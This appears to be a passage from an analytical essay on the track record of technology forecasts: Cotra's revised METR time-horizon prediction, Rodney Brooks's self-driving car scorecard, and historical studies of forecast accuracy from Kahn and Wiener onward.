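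A forecast by someone who follows AI closely can also prove too low within weeks. In Planned Obsolescence's *Revisiting a prediction ten months early* (2026), Ajeya Cotra of METR reconsidered a forecast she had made on 14 January. At the time of the forecast, the longest time horizon METR had measured on software tasks was about five hours, and the trend since 2019 implied a little under 20 hours by the end of 2026. Cotra allowed for possible acceleration and chose a median of 24 hours, with a 20 per cent chance of less than about 15 hours and a 20 per cent chance of more than about 40.

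METR's February estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was already about 12 hours. One more doubling in the next ten months would have reached Cotra's median, whereas doubling every four months would give about 68 hours. She raised her guess to more than 100 hours. She did not take METR's estimate literally because it was so imprecise, but she had other evidence. The model had solved 14 of METR's 19 longest software tasks at least some of the time. Agents had also written a web browser and a C compiler from precise specifications, which would take a person weeks or months.

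Cotra also thought that very long tasks might be easier than their length suggests. A programmer can't usefully split an hour of debugging among several people, but a team can divide a month-long project into parts. If agents can divide projects this way, reliable work on tasks of about 80 hours might let them make progress on projects of any size, and the measured horizon could grow faster than exponentially.

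The February result showed faster growth than Cotra had assumed, but it did not refute her January forecast, which was for the end of the year. The 40 hours later reported for GPT-6 Astra would be at the top of her original middle range and well below her revised guess. If that figure is right, her first forecast was too low, but she may have raised it too much.

### Brooks's scorecard

Rodney Brooks, a roboticist and a member of the AAAI panel, has kept one of the longest public records among sceptics. On 1 January 2018 he published dated predictions about self-driving cars, AI and robotics, and human spaceflight, and promised to review them every year until 2050. He labelled them "no earlier than" a year, "by" a year, or "not in my lifetime", which he defined as not before 2050, so even his strongest label does not claim that something is impossible.

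The table compares some of Brooks's predictions about cars in the United States with the events he describes in *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* (Brooks, 2026).

| Prediction | No earlier than | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Driverless taxis in 10 major cities | 2025 | Waymo served 5 at the end of 2025 and planned 5 more for 2026 |
| Driverless taxis in 50 of the 100 biggest cities | 2028 | Still far off |
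| A driverless taxi service in one major city that takes passengers between any two places | 2032 | Waymo offered something similar in San Francisco by the end of 2024, with remote human help |
| Electric cars reach 30% of sales | 2027 | Under 8.5% in the first nine months of 2025 |

Brooks also collected 20 predictions that company executives had made about self-driving cars, mostly in 2017. Eighteen were due by the end of 2025, and by his count none had come true.

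Brooks's verdict on the taxis depends on what counts as driverless. Waymo's cars have nobody at the wheel, but they can ask remote staff for advice. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, the cars met more than 7,000 dark traffic signals and sent so many requests for confirmation that replies came late and the waiting cars added to the congestion. Brooks is right that the service needs more human help than its promoters said it would. But a passenger can order a car with no driver, and many people would count that as the predicted technology.

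Brooks grades his own predictions and has not used the same definition throughout. By his own account, the San Francisco service looks like what he had predicted for no earlier than 2032, but it arrived eight years before that. He does not count this as an error because the service has remote staff. But in Brooks (2026), *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, he accepts services with remote staff when judging his forecast about 50 cities, which holds under either definition. A judge who used the looser definition for both would probably mark the 2032 prediction as badly wrong. In the same post, Brooks also ruled on seven predictions before their dates, all in his own favour except one about spaceflight and possibly one about parking bans.

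"No earlier than" predictions are also easy for a pessimist to get right. Someone who predicted "no earlier than 2100" for every new technology would score very well for decades. Brooks's prediction about electric cars will count as correct even if they take until 2050 to reach 30 per cent of sales, and he admits the prediction was probably far too optimistic. His "by" predictions are a better test of whether he is too pessimistic. In one, he predicted that researchers would generally agree on the next big thing in AI between 2023 and 2027. Language models fit that prediction well, though he says he had no idea what the next big thing would be.

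The scorecard is still good evidence against the timetables of 2017. Brooks attributes his success to considering several speeds separately, including how fast researchers have ideas and how fast companies deploy a technology at scale. A model can win a mathematics medal as soon as it solves the problems, while a taxi company also needs permits, vehicles, staff and a way to make money in one city after another. Deployment can sometimes be fast, however. Brooks did not foresee how quickly SpaceX would expand its use of the Falcon 9 rocket, from 46 launches in total when he made his predictions to 582 eight years later.

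### Older technology forecasts

In *The Year 2000* (1967), the American futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener listed 100 technical innovations that they considered very likely by the end of the century. In *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?* (2002), Albright reported how eight experienced technologists graded each forecast, from 1 (a remarkable prediction that had come true) to 5 (a baffling one). Albright counted forecasts with an average grade of 2 or lower as accurate, and about 45 per cent met that standard.

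Kahn and Wiener had expected far more of their forecasts to succeed. Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from “The Year 2000”*, quotes them as saying they would probably agree with 90 to 95 per cent of the estimates. It isn't quite clear whether they meant that this many would come true. They also published 25 "less likely" possibilities, on which they would accept even-money bets, give or take a factor of five. The highest odds in that range, five to one in favour, imply a probability of 83 per cent, so items on the main list should have been more likely than that. Muehlhauser concluded that they were hugely overconfident, though he noted that many items were ambiguous and that nobody had asked other experts in 1967 for comparison.

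*What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?* reports accuracy of about 80 per cent for forecasts about computers and communication, and 50 per cent or less for each of the other eight fields. The best forecasts included those of business computers and satellite broadcasts to homes, while the worst included those of human hibernation and mining with nuclear explosives. Albright attributes successful long-term forecasts to sustained trends in which falling costs let more people develop new applications. Kay (1998), in *The future is not what it used to be*, writes that projecting the earlier pace of progress forward from 1966 would have overestimated change in materials, transport and medicines, but underestimated it in electronics. Some innovations failed for lack of demand. Kay writes that automated grocery stores, for example, were feasible but people did not want them.

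Like the successful part of that list, AI has falling costs and sustained trends, but robots and taxis also depend on fields where forecasters did worse. The list is much better evidence about dates than about limits, because a technology that had not arrived by 2000 may still arrive. Albright's judges had a separate grade for "not yet".

*The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940* (Wise, 1976) compared American predictions with what followed. Fewer than half had come true or were on the way to doing so, but predictions of no change were no more accurate than predictions of change. Expertise made little difference, which is a reason not to give too much weight to the majority view among the AAAI respondents. Wise also found that people predicted the effects of technologies less accurately than the technologies themselves.

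*An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues, 2013) tested nine possible influences on accuracy and found that only two mattered. Forecasts were more accurate when they used quantitative methods and when they covered shorter periods. Both findings suggest that projections of next year's benchmark scores are more likely to be accurate than opinions about whether AGI will ever exist.

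### How the records fit together

A person could consistently have believed in 2022 that AI would win olympiad gold by 2025, that driverless taxis would not reach 50 big American cities before 2028, that scaling alone would never produce AGI, and that AGI was still possible. The first belief has proved right and the second probably will, but neither outcome settles the last two. The olympiad result refutes only the doubt that AI would win gold by 2025. The AAAI respondents doubted that scaling alone would produce AGI. If another method produced it, that would refute the claim that AGI is impossible, but not their doubt about scaling.

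Williams argues that the forecasting record on capabilities favours people who expect rapid progress over many of their critics. Besides the olympiad forecast, he cites a scenario of AI up to 2026 that has held up surprisingly well. Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author of *AI 2027*, wrote it in 2021. The tournament supports Williams's argument as far as benchmarks go. A single successful scenario adds less, because people remember the scenarios that did well, just as they remember famous bad predictions. Brooks's record is also a reason not to assume that accurate forecasts of capabilities will correctly predict how soon people use them.

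The comparison also depends on which questions can be scored early. The tournament's four AI outcomes in the table all came from tests with checkable answers, on which AI has improved especially quickly. Questions about employment in rich countries and software's share of the American economy will not resolve until 2030. Brooks's list probably favours scepticism because he chose many physical products, which have to work in streets and homes.

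Forecasters have almost never been asked whether something is truly impossible. One of the closest questions in the tournament was whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2030 that AGI exists, to which superforecasters gave a 1 per cent chance and experts 9 per cent. His affirmation would be strong evidence against the claim that AGI is impossible, but even without it, AGI could still arrive in 2031. Choosing the forecasters with the best short-term record may not help with distant questions either, because accuracy on the tournament's 38 resolved questions had almost no correlation with participants' beliefs about the risks to humanity by 2100.
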